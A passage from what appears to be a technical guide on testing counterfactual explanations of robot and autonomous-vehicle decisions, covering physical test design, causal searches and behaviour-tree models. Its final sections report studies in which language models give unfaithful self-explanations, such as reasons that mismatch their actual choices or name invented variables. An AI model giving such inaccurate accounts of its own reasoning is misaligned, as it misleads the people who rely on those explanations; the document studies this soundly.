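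An explanation may also attribute a problem to the robot's settings. In *CARE*, Hossen, Kharade and colleagues (2023) learned a causal model of navigation settings from 400 missions in which a simulated Husky had to visit five places. They ranked the settings by their estimated effect on energy use and mission success. Then they took a pair of settings from each of the first, third and fourth ranks and ran 50 trials per pair, changing only that pair and leaving the other settings at their defaults. If the ranking was right, changing the top pair should make the results vary most.

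The physical Husky's energy use had a variance of 64.4 for the top-ranked pair, 26.6 for the third and 12.4 for the fourth. The lower-ranked pairs act like a sham change, because they show what happens when somebody changes settings that should matter less. For mission success, the variances were also in the predicted order but much closer together, at 2.46, 2.17 and 1.60. These differences could be due to chance. With 50 trials per pair and normally distributed results, one variance has to be about 1.8 times another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the largest here is only 1.5 times the smallest.

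This comparison shows which settings matter in general. To test a counterfactual explanation of one failed mission, the tester would correct the named setting and send the robot out again under the same conditions. This is easier than changing a scene, because the tester can set a number in a program exactly. The model may not suit another robot, however. When Hossen and colleagues used it to diagnose faults in a physical TurtleBot 3, its accuracy was 8% lower than for the simulated Husky. *CURE* (2024) also examines how well a causal model learned from simulated data transfers to physical robots, but its purpose is to find better settings.

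### Predictions from edited pictures

The largest physical comparison of this kind is in *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which reports predictions of how often a robot arm would succeed at picking and placing objects if its surroundings changed. The researchers used an image generator to edit pictures from the robot's cameras, for example to add a large black bin at the edge of the table. They then measured how unusual each edited picture was to the controller by comparing the controller's internal representation of it with those of ordinary pictures. The predicted failure rate was the share of edited pictures that were more unusual than a set limit.

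They built twelve such conditions physically and ran more than 500 trials with two controllers, or about 20 for each controller in each condition if the trials were spread evenly. On average, the predicted success rate differed from the measured one by 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. Changing the table's height cut one controller's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. This would have surprised many people, but the method correctly predicted that the table's height would matter much more.

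With an average error of 19 points, the method can detect an effect as large as the table's but could miss a change from 65% to 50%. It predicts only how often the robot will succeed, so it cannot confirm that a named change would have made the robot turn right instead of left. The study does show that a laboratory can build a dozen altered scenes and run each one repeatedly. Nobody has reported doing this for counterfactual explanations of a robot's decisions. Evaluations in simulation remain common. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, used two driving simulators to evaluate explanations that name the obstacles behind a crash.

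### Choosing and placing the objects

Suppose a tester wants to repeat the first TurtleBot3 test with a closer match. The search used min_distance, so its scene only adds objects to the room, but it adds five virtual obstacles and the tester has one box. Before moving any furniture, the tester should calculate the scan for a scene with only that box and query the controller with it. If the action is still in B, the simpler scene is a fair version of the explanation. Otherwise, the other obstacles contributed, and the tester has to build them too. This check takes minutes at a desk and avoids testing a scene that the explanation never covered.

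The tester should measure positions from the laser's centre, since the calculated distances start there. The robot's heading needs particular care because an error of 2 degrees, the spacing of the beams, shifts the entire scan by one reading. It also makes an object two metres away appear about 7 cm to the side of its true position. The goal's direction and distance have to match too.

The robot's sensor must be able to detect the object correctly. A flat laser scan covers a single height, so it misses a box that is too low, and an overhanging box may block the robot at a height the scan doesn't cover. Glass and shiny black surfaces can return poor readings. For a robot with a camera, colour, shadows and background also matter.

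Removing an object raises a different problem, because it can reveal something that the altered input left out. Suppose the box in the doorway was hiding a chair. Leaving the chair in place tests the claim "If the box had not been there, I would have gone through" as it applies to this corridor, while removing the chair tests the altered input that the method produced. The written plan should state which of the two is being tested.

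Some explanations can be tested without adding or removing objects. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes 26 scenes made from 13 pairs of household objects, with each pair in two layouts that exchange left and right. The paper did not use these scenes to test explanations, but they would suit one such as "I reached left because the mug was on the left." The two layouts have the same objects, table and lighting, and differ only in the objects' positions.

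### Comparing the scan before the robot moves

With the scene built and the motors off, the tester records a series of scans, say 50, and compares them with the altered input. A close match is possible only before the robot moves, because movement changes the readings. The spread among the scans shows how much each reading varies through noise alone.

Adding up the differences between the two scans is a poor way to compare them, because placement errors of the same size can produce very different totals. Suppose a box 30 cm wide should stand one metre in front of the sensor, with a wall behind it three metres from the sensor. Nine beams should hit the box. If the box is 2 cm too close, those nine readings are each about 2 cm too short, a total of 18 cm. If it is 2 cm too far to the left, the rightmost beam misses it and hits the wall, and that one reading is two metres too long, more than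 ten times the previous total. The tester should therefore check separately that the right number of beams hit the box, that the distances to its front agree to within a few centimetres, and that the rest of the room matches.

To check whether a single wrong reading at an edge changes the controller's action, the tester can query the controller with all 50 recorded scans and count how many of its actions fall in B. If all do, the robot's first movement should match the prediction, provided the motors carry out the commands. If only half do, the explanation depends on differences too small to control by placing boxes.

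But the tester must not look at these answers while still adjusting the scene. Someone who moves the box until the controller returns the foil has searched for a new explanation by hand. The physical run will then pass because the scene was chosen to produce the foil, just as a search's own result passes a direct query. The safest order is to adjust the box by comparing scans only, fix its position, save the final scans, do the run, and then query the controller.

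Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise that the people who demonstrate a task to the robot should not evaluate the robot, because they know best how to arrange a scene so that it succeeds. For the same reason, whoever developed the explanation method should not place the boxes.

### Running and scoring

The robot then runs in the altered, original and sham scenes, following the order and number of runs set in the written plan. The tester takes a new scan before each run, because people or the robot may have moved the boxes since the last scan.

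A single pass-or-fail result per run would lose much of what these tests can show. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest answering yes-or-no questions about each stage of a task. One of their controllers flipped a pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the whole task, which included serving it on a plate, in only 4. For the second TurtleBot3 test, an evaluator could record whether the first action was a forward speed of at least 0.6, whether the robot touched a box and whether it reached its goal. The first question tests the explanation that the search produced, and the second tests for the crash that Remman and Lekkas hoped for.

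### Safety

A tester may have to build a scene in which the robot is expected to do something dangerous. Cardboard boxes are suitable obstacles for a small robot because a collision damages neither. For a heavier robot, the tester needs soft obstacles, a clear area around it and a person with an emergency stop.

Protective measures, such as a speed limit or a separate collision-avoidance program, can change the result by overriding the controller. The robot may then stop in front of a box that the controller would have hit, making the explanation appear false. The same limits have to apply in every scene, and the log should include both the controller's command and the command that reached the motors. Evaluators can then score a claim about the next action from the controller's command alone, so the emergency stop can end the run after the first half-metre.

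A test of "If the person had been a metre closer, I would not have braked" should not use a real person, because the explanation predicts that the robot won't brake. A dummy can take the person's place if the robot's software classifies it as a person, which the tester can check in the recorded data before the run. If the software classifies the dummy as furniture, the run doesn't test the explanation, which is about how the robot responds to a person.

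### Changes that nobody can build

No arrangement of objects will reproduce DiCE's noise-like scans, so a direct query is the only test for them.

Other changes, such as removing a supporting wall, are possible in principle but not in the actual building. The tester can rebuild the corridor in a large hall with movable panels and leave out the panel that represents the wall. As with a simulation, the tester must first confirm that the robot stops in a copy of the original corridor. A panel corridor without the rubber strip would fail this check.

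Virtual obstacles are a compromise when the altered scene adds something too large or too dangerous to build. The robot drives through a real, empty hall while a program calculates which laser beams would hit the virtual obstacle from the robot's current position and shortens those readings before they reach the controller. The test uses the real wheels, floor and delays, and a collision with the virtual obstacle does no damage. However, the program needs the robot's accurate position, and the test cannot show how the laser would respond to a real surface.

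The same trick is dangerous for changes that remove something. If the program hides a real wall from the controller, the robot may drive into it.

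## Testing whether each named cause matters

Suppose the robot at the doorway had said, "If the box and the potted plant had not been there, I would have gone through." A tester removes both, and the robot goes through in all ten runs. The explanation is valid, but the plant may have had nothing to do with the stop. Someone who hears the explanation will assume that both objects mattered, and may clear the plants from every doorway in the building.

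Automated methods also produce such explanations. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that changes a simulated machine's inputs until a failed test passes. In the paper's main example, a car's engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within 10 seconds. DeCaF's solution changes the throttle in the first 7 seconds, the brake between about 17 and 33 seconds, and the throttle again from about 36 to 42 seconds. If the limit applies only to the first 10 seconds, the last two changes come too late to prevent the failure.

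To measure how often a change matters, Ghazal and colleagues took each valid counterfactual, restored the original values of one input at a time and reran the simulation. If the failure returned, the change to that input had mattered. They tried six versions of DeCaF on three simulated driving systems. The most successful version fixed 82% of the failures, but its necessity score, the share of valid counterfactuals whose changes mattered, was 0.55. A version that searched at random fixed 55% of the failures and scored 0.86 for necessity. The most successful version looks up the nearest passing test in its stored examples, and on two of the three systems the test it returned differed from the failed one in every value.

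The score of 0.55 may even be too high. All six versions scored 1.00 on a cruise-control system, for which the paper mentions only one input, the acceleration of the car ahead. If there is no other input, undoing the change to it restores the failed test, which guarantees a perfect score. On the other two systems, the most successful version scored 0.53 and 0.13. The test also restores all of an input's values together, so it cannot distinguish the effect of an early throttle change from that of a late one.

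### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Testing one cause at a time can also make a real cause look irrelevant. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. If one match is enough to burn the forest, removing either arsonist alone would not prevent the fire, so a test that removes one at a time makes both look irrelevant.

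Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causality that handles such cases. It deals with the causes of a single past event and allows changes to several things at once. Elimelech and colleagues applied it to a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles. They treated the neural network that steers the car as a black box and asked which obstacles were enough to cause the crash. Yaacov and colleagues also asked what would have had to be absent for the crash not to happen, which is the question a counterfactual explanation answers.

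Let V be all the obstacles in the crash scene. A tester keeps some of them, the set S, removes the rest and runs the car again. Then

O(S) = 1 if the car crashes as it did originally, and 0 otherwise

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles S that causes the crash on an otherwise empty track. That is, O(S) = 1, and O is 0 for every smaller subset of S. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles N whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. That is, O(V∖N) = 0, where V∖N is all the obstacles except those in N, and removing only part of N leaves O at 1.

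In the example that Yaacov and colleagues use, the car hits obstacle 6.

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

If only obstacle 3 is removed, the robot still crashes, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. "If obstacle 3 had not been there, I would not have crashed" is therefore false, even though obstacle 3 belongs to a sufficient explanation. Removing only obstacle 1 doesn't prevent the crash either, because obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both does prevent it, so "If obstacles 1 and 3 had not been there, I would not have crashed" is true of this crash, although those two obstacles could not have caused it by themselves.

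"Necessary" means that the change fails if the tester leaves out any part of it. Other changes can also prevent this crash, such as removing obstacle 6, which the car hit.

The tester should therefore start from the altered scene, with obstacles 1 and 3 both gone, and put each one back on its own. If the crash returns each time, both obstacles matter. A tester who started from the original scene and removed one obstacle at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, just as the simple test wrongly cleared both arsonists.

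*Sufficient and necessary causation are dual* (Künnemann, 2017) formally relates the two kinds of cause. In practice, a tester who knows one or two sufficient explanations still can't tell what to remove, because there may be others and because extra obstacles can prevent a car crash as well as cause one.

Elimelech and colleagues allow an explanation to include only obstacles the car observed, since an obstacle it never saw cannot have affected its steering. Unseen obstacles must still stay on the track during the test, because the car may reach them once it gets past the original crash site.

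### Searching by degree of responsibility

With 18 removable obstacles, there are 18 ways to remove one, 153 ways to remove two and 816 ways to remove three. An exhaustive search tries them in that order until the outcome changes. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by first estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes the obstacle)

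An obstacle that belongs to no necessary explanation has a responsibility of 0. In the example, obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1 because removing it alone prevents the crash, and obstacles 1 and 3 have ½ each. Calculating these values exactly would take as long as the exhaustive search, so the algorithm estimates them from a random sample:

1. Run the original scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and the tester may remove.
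2. Choose 50 random selections of these obstacles, and run the scene once without each selection.
3. Keep the selections whose removal changed the outcome. Discard any that contain a smaller selection that also did.
4. Score each obstacle 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining selection that includes it. Score all other obstacles 0.
5. Remove obstacles from the original scene in order of score, highest first, until the outcome changes.
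6. Try subsets of the removed obstacles and return a smaller one if it still changes the outcome.

Elimelech and colleagues used a similar search to find sufficient explanations for 32 crashes, and their results show how much the last step matters. In scenes with 15 obstacles, a median of three was enough to cause the crash. When the search used 100 random removals to estimate responsibility and skipped the last step, it returned a median of 9.5 obstacles, most of them irrelevant. Adding the last step reduced the median to three but raised the number of runs from 109 to 1,261, more than the 1,152 needed for an exhaustive search. With 200 random removals, the whole search took only 399 runs because a better ranking left fewer subsets to try.

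Yaacov and colleagues tested their search for necessary explanations on 12 track designs in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, and three in the more detailed MetaDrive. Each design had 100 failing scenes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. The search could not remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that answer would be uninteresting. On a short, narrow, winding LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles, the search took 161 runs, compared with 442 for an exhaustive search. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 runs, compared with 340. Across all the settings, it took about 5% to 78% fewer runs than the exhaustive search.

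Most of these searches still took far more runs than a laboratory could do with a physical robot. Anyone testing on one therefore has to start from an existing explanation and check its parts.

### Validity and distance

Yaacov and colleagues also used necessary explanations to generate counterfactual scenes. Their method uses a third of its runs to find such explanations and the rest to move the obstacles in them to random positions, leaving the other obstacles in place. They compared it with the most successful version of DeCaF and with a random search that could move any obstacle.

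In LiteRacer, the proposed method and random search did equally well on validity, as both found a valid counterfactual for every scene when each had 400 runs. MetaDrive was harder, and the table shows for how many of 20 scenes each method found a valid counterfactual within 100 runs when there were 19 obstacles.

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
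| Curved | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Straight | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| Mixed | 16 | 9 | 10 |

Yaacov and colleagues report that their method was the best in every MetaDrive setting with 400 runs. With 300 runs, random search did slightly better in one setting, the curved track, where it succeeded in 18 of 20 scenes and their method in 17. Each setting had only 20 scenes, so differences of one or two mean little. Their method's advantage is clearest on the straight track.

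The comparison may underrate DeCaF, which learns from examples of passed and failed tests. When Ghazal and colleagues evaluated it, they collected examples for each requirement with up to 50 searches of up to 300 simulations each. In the comparison, it had 100 to 400 runs and worked with obstacle positions instead of throttle and brake signals.

Yaacov and colleagues measured distance by how far the obstacles' positions differed between the original and altered scenes. They used only scenes in which all three methods succeeded. With 400 runs, their method produced the closest counterfactuals in 74 of 75 settings. On the short, narrow, winding track with 15 obstacles, the average distances were 0.25 for their method, 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search.

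Even a counterfactual with a small distance may include unnecessary changes. Suppose the crash stops only when a tester removes both obstacle 1 and obstacle 3, and the search moves both. Moving obstacle 1 alone might still have been enough, because its new position could make the car take a different path, an effect that removing it could not have. Each finished counterfactual therefore needs its own test, in which the tester moves the obstacles back one at a time. The paper reports no such test.

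### What counts as success

These figures depend on what counts as avoiding the crash. Elimelech and colleagues classify crashes by the obstacle the car hits. This makes sense for a sufficient explanation, which should account for the specific crash that happened. In one of their examples, removing an obstacle makes the car crash into a different one, and they rightly conclude that the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash.

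Yaacov and colleagues keep this classification for necessary explanations, where it is too lenient. If removing obstacles makes the car miss obstacle 6 but hit obstacle 9, O changes from 1 to 0, and the removed obstacles count as a necessary explanation. But someone who hears "If obstacles 1 and 3 had not been there, I would not have crashed" expects the car to reach the end of the track. A tester using the same rule could also accept the false explanation at the doorway. If the tester classified stops by the nearest object, a robot that stopped at the rubber strip after the box was removed would count as having changed its behaviour.

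The paper's stated goal is to find a similar scene in which the car passes, but its definition of validity requires only that the car avoid the original failure. It does not report how many of its valid counterfactuals ended in a different crash. The simulators already record whether the car completed the track, so a tester could report both how often the car avoids the original crash and how often it finishes without any crash. Only the second rate measures validity for counterfactuals meant to show the car succeeding.

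### Independent obstacles and repeatable runs

The method assumes that a tester can remove any obstacle without affecting the others. This is true of separate obstacles on a simulated track, but in a building, the box might be holding a door open or supporting a second box. Removing it would then change two things, and the tester would attribute the effect of both to the box. The tester can prop the door open before removing the box, or treat the box and the door as a single cause.

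The method also assumes that the same scene always gives the same result. If chance affects the result, a search with many trials is likely to find false causes. Suppose the car misses the obstacle by luck in 5% of runs. Even if none of the 50 random removals has an effect, there is a 92% chance that at least one will seem to prevent the crash (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If that removal involved a single obstacle, the obstacle would get the highest possible responsibility. Osikowicz and colleagues found no flaky scenes in MetaDrive, which supports the assumption for that simulator. For a physical robot, a tester has to replace O with the share of runs that end in the original outcome, and decide in advance how large a change in that share counts as an effect.

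The same simulator finds and checks each counterfactual, so the reported validity rates measure only how often a search succeeds within its budget. Rerunning the counterfactuals in the other simulator would have been a more independent test.

The guarantee that the algorithm will find a necessary explanation also depends on the assumption that removing all the obstacles prevents the crash. In the experiment, the obstacle that the car hit could not be removed, so the assumption holds only if the car can avoid that obstacle when it is the only one on the track. One extra run per scene would check this.

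### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Responsibility based on removal cannot distinguish an obstacle that needs a nudge from one that has to go. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore allow obstacles to move, and redefine responsibility as

responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the distance between the original scene and the nearest altered scene that avoids the crash by a change involving that obstacle.

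In one crash scene, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 avoids the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. The new values, estimated from 200 random changes, range from 0.36 for obstacle 0 to 0.90 for obstacle 8. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 have the three highest values and together form the only sufficient explanation.

In the same scene, extra obstacles can prevent a crash. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash when they are the only ones on the track. When only obstacle 0 is removed, those three remain but the car does not crash, so some of the other obstacles must be diverting the car away from the crash.

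In scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles, the new ranking generally led to a sufficient explanation in fewer runs than the old one. It also did better at placing the obstacles from all the possible explanations near the top of the list. On a short, narrow, winding track with 12 obstacles, it scored 0.45 out of 1 on this measure, while the old ranking scored 0.10. On a straight MetaDrive track with 10 obstacles, both scored 0.41.

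Allowing objects to move suits physical tests, because "if the box had been 40 cm further left" is often a more useful explanation than one that removes the box. A high responsibility value also warns the tester to place that object carefully, since a small shift can change the outcome. But the values depend on how distance is measured. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues give positions as fractions of the track's width and length, so moving an obstacle across a tenth of a narrow track counts the same as moving it along a tenth of a long one. A tester moving real boxes should measure distance in metres. A random sample may also miss the smallest change that alters the outcome, which makes the estimated responsibility too low.

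### Three objects in 30 runs

None of these studies used a physical robot. The effort a physical test takes depends mainly on how many causes act together. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026), in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, test faulty components such as a speedometer or radar by replacing them with ones that work as specified. They call the size of the largest minimal set of causes the degree of interaction. If it is 1, replacing one part at a time will find every cause, but if it is higher, the tester also has to replace parts in combination.

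Suppose the robot at the doorway says, "If the box, the chair and the bin had not been there, I would have gone through." Each object can be present or absent, so there are eight possible scenes. Testing each scene ten times would take 80 runs, or nearly three days if a tester can do 30 a day.

A tester who can afford only 30 runs should keep five scenes and run each six times.

| Objects in place | Prediction if all three matter | Runs |
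|---|---|---|
| Box, chair and bin | Stops | 6 |
| None | Goes through | 6 |
| Box only | Stops | 6 |
| Chair only | Stops | 6 |
| Bin only | Stops | 6 |

The first two scenes test whether the whole change works. The other three put back one object at a time. If the robot goes through with only the bin in place, the explanation names an object that did not need to be moved. These three scenes also partly serve as a sham change, because the tester has removed two objects from each and the explanation still implies that the robot will stop.

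Six runs per scene are enough if the results are clear. If the robot goes through in all six runs of the empty doorway and in none of the six with the bin, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002. A single exception raises it to about 0.015. The plan compares the empty doorway with each of the other four scenes, so a tester who wants a separate verdict on each comparison should require a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four), which a result with one exception would not meet. The claim that all three objects matter is accepted only if every comparison passes, so a threshold of 0.05 for each is enough. Spreading the 30 runs over all eight scenes would leave three or four per scene, and three are too few to reach 0.05 even if the split is perfect.

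The plan leaves out the three scenes with two objects in place. If the robot stops for any one object, it will usually stop for two, but the crash scene with obstacles 7, 8 and 9 shows that an extra object can sometimes help. The tester can run the omitted scenes in simulation first. If the simulated robot goes through with the chair and the bin in place, removing the box alone may be enough, and six of the physical runs would be better used on that scene than on one of the single-object scenes.

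## Testing an explanation method where the true cause is known

The tests so far check whether the cause named in an explanation is real. A tester can also introduce a cause and check whether the explanation method finds it. Suppose a robot drives through an empty doorway, but stops when the tester puts a box in the opening and changes nothing else. The box caused the stop, so the method's explanation should name the box.

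Love and colleagues ran this test on simulated robots controlled by behaviour trees. The target recovery rate is their term for the share of cases in which the method identifies the introduced cause.

### How a behaviour tree makes decisions

A behaviour tree is a branching structure of checks and actions that the robot's program works through repeatedly. Each pass, called a tick, starts at the root and takes the branches from left to right. The branches end in leaves. A condition leaf checks something, such as whether the doorway is clear, and returns success or failure. An action leaf does something, such as driving, and can also return "running" if it has not finished.

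The nodes above the leaves determine which leaves run. A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A fallback node also runs them in order, but moves on to the next only when one fails. The doorway robot might have this tree:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is the doorway clear?
    - Action: drive through
  - Action: wait

When a box is in the doorway, the condition fails, so the sequence fails without running "drive through" and the fallback node moves on to "wait".

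### From the tree to a causal model

Love and colleagues' method turns the tree into a causal model, which has a rule for calculating each variable from those that influence it. Every node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned. Action leaves get a third, for the action chosen. Many of the links between variables follow from the tree's structure. For example, "drive through" runs only if the condition to its left succeeded, and "wait" runs only if the sequence failed.

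The tree does not show how the world works, so a person has to list which variables each leaf reads, which variables it can change and which actions it can choose. They also write a state model of how variables outside the tree affect one another, for example that a box in the opening makes the doorway count as blocked. An action can change a variable that a later leaf reads, so the model keeps separate copies of the variable for before and after the action.

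To answer "Why A and not B?", the method loads the recorded values and considers each variable that could have influenced A, one at a time. It tries each of the variable's other possible values and recalculates everything that depends on it. If B results, that change is an explanation. If no single change works, the method tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit. It returns every explanation that changes the fewest variables. If the question is why "drive through" did not run, the answers would include both the box and the failed doorway check.

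### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the tree from a default starting state and record which nodes ran, what they returned and which actions they chose.
2. Change one variable, the target, and run the tree again.
3. Find the first difference between the two records. If there is none, discard the case.
4. Ask why the altered run differed from the default run at that point.
5. Count a recovery if the target appears anywhere among the explanations.

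The rate is then

target recovery rate = cases in which the explanations include the target / cases in which the behaviour changed

Love and colleagues first generated 450 random combinations of a tree and a small world. The trees had 2, 4 or 8 leaves, and the worlds had 4, 8 or 12 true-or-false variables. Flipping one variable at a time gave 1,800 comparisons. The behaviour stayed the same in 1,113 of them, and the method recovered the target in all of the other 687.

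In their second experiment, Love and colleagues simulated the robot from their memory-exercise example. After each of the user's answers, the robot can go on to a new sequence, repeat the old one or end the session. Its tree has 33 nodes, and 26 variables describe the task and the user. A default user scored 0.8 out of 1 for attention, memory and reactivity, and 0 for frustration. Love and colleagues either raised frustration to 1 or lowered one of the other three scores to 0, and ran each change with 50 random seeds. The behaviour changed in 196 of the 200 comparisons, and the recovery rate was again 100%. The explanation method took half a second on average to produce an answer.

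### Surplus causes

A method that named every variable in the model would also score 100%, but the search was more selective. With the random trees, it tried an average of 17 changes per question and returned 3.7 explanations. Picking that many changes at random would have included the target only about a fifth of the time. The lists could still be long, though, as they were in the memory exercise.

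| Change to the simulated user | Average number of explanations | Largest number |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration raised to 1 | 1.13 | 7 |
| Attention lowered to 0 | 11.22 | 21 |
| Reactivity lowered to 0 | 7.31 | 37 |
| Memory lowered to 0 | 18.64 | 37 |
| All | 9.71 | 37 |

Only one node in the tree reads the frustration score, while memory and the variables it influences affect five nodes. A caregiver who receives 37 explanations will struggle to find the useful one. If the robot picked one at random, it would name the target less than 3% of the time.

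The extra explanations may also be true. The box and the failed doorway check both caused the stop, because the box made the check fail. Counting everything except the target as an error would penalise correct answers. It is better for the tester to make each named change in the robot's real program and measure how often it produces the behaviour the explanation predicts. The tester can also add a decoy by changing something the program never reads, such as wall colour for a robot that steers by laser. Any explanation that names the wall colour is then false. Testers should report the recovery rate alongside the number of causes named and the share that passed these checks.

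### What a correct model guarantees

The perfect score on the random trees was guaranteed as long as the model was correct and the software had no errors. The two runs were deterministic and differed only in the target, so restoring the target's original value, which is one of the changes the search tries, must recreate the default run. The experiment is therefore a thorough check of the software, but it does not show how well the method works when the model is wrong.

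In one of Love and colleagues' examples, an action changes variable b, b influences d, and a later leaf chooses its action based on d. If the link from b to d is missing, the explanations can include d but never b or the action that changed it. Suppose the doorway robot switches on a headlamp, and the glare makes its floor sensor report a drop, so the robot stops. Without a link from the lamp to the sensor, an explanation of the stop can include the sensor reading but never the lamp. Someone who doesn't know which variables a leaf reads could link it to all of them, but the search would then have many more changes to try.

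The memory exercise could not reveal such gaps, because its state model followed the same rules as the simulation. A tester could measure how much the gaps matter by deleting links at random and repeating the comparisons. A more realistic test would use a state model written by someone who has not seen the simulator's code.

The simulated user's accuracy and response time varied, but both runs in each comparison used the same random seed. A physical robot's runs differ by chance even when nobody changes anything, so the first difference between two runs may have nothing to do with the target. Love and colleagues say their biggest limitation is probably the assumption that the robot and world are deterministic. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) also lists noise and uncertainty among the challenges of explaining robots that work around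 people. A physical version of the test would need repeated runs with and without the box, and should include only questions about decisions that reliably differ between the two.

### Explanations written by language models

Love and colleagues also gave the memory-exercise comparisons to two language models, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and deepseek-r1:32b (32 billion). Each model received a description of the task, the tree and the state model, the full record of the run, and examples of correct explanations. The researchers used one prompt to request a single reason and another to request several reasons with their counterfactuals.

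| Model and prompt | Usable answers | Target recovery | Answers with invented variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 190 | 6% | 188 |
| phi4, several reasons | 195 | 20% | 161 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 195 | 45% | 8 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, several reasons | 179 | 53% | 31 |

Some invented names were close to real ones, but others, such as "CompletionStatus", matched nothing in the prompt.

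Target recovery is a harsh measure for a model that is allowed only one reason, because naming a different true cause earns no credit. When prompted for one reason, deepseek-r1:32b recovered the target 45% of the time, but 59% of its reasons named a variable that the causal search had also found. The search could return 37 explanations and get full credit if one of them named the target. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap between the methods, although a model whose reasons are wrong four times in ten is still unreliable. Love and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the task into several prompts might work better.

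Both models are small and old by 2026 standards. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on written questions rather than robot decisions. Each model answered a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how it would answer a related question that differed in one or two details. They made each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

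gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not have guessed.

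About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. It did swerve when the men and women were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about counterfactual explanations in particular. Language models did not try to predict their own answers when they wrote a counterfactual, and telling them to did not significantly improve the results. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can convey roughly what matters to a model and still be wrong about the smallest change that would alter its answer. "The box made me stop" may therefore be more reliable than "I would have gone through if the box had been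 20 cm further left."

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human users and language models as predictors. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, ran a similar test with a physical robot, ARI, in the entrance hall of a university building. ARI followed a known rule. It multiplied its confidence in detecting each person by that person's apparent engagement, and greeted the person with the highest score if the score passed a threshold. Otherwise it gave a general greeting. A search over a causal model produced the explanations.

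The 92 participants predicted what ARI would do in a slightly different scene, scoring 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The average score was 0.06 without an explanation, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. Love and colleagues report that reasons helped and that adding counterfactuals cancelled the benefit, and both differences were significant at the 5% level in their regressions. But the averages differ by less than a quarter of the standard deviation within each group, and simple t-tests on the published figures give p-values of about 0.5 and 0.4, so the study is weak evidence either way. It also measured how well people understood the explanations rather than whether the explanations were faithful, so a true explanation that confused people would have scored badly.

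### Models that give reasons before they act

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and text into movements for a robot or car. Some write out their reasoning first, for example that a pedestrian is crossing and the car should slow down. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the planned path depends on this text. They edited the written reasoning of four driving models, had each model plan a path from the edited text and the original images, and measured how far the path moved.

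Some edits changed the meaning, for example by replacing "left" with "right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. As a control, Manalu and colleagues paraphrased the text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect from that of each edit. The table gives the largest effects as percentages of the shift that blanking the cameras caused.

| Model | Changing the meaning | Deleting or filling | Path ends on the stated side |
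|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 4% | 8% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 3% | 71 of 155 |

The figures for AutoVLA come from DriveLM, one of two datasets Manalu and colleagues tested it on. The pattern was similar on the other dataset.

AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, but changing the text's meaning moved the path only a little. The text and the path probably both follow from the images and the car's recent motion. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to changes in meaning, but its path ended on the stated side less than half the time. That measure may wrongly count small manoeuvres as failures, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right still ends up on the right.

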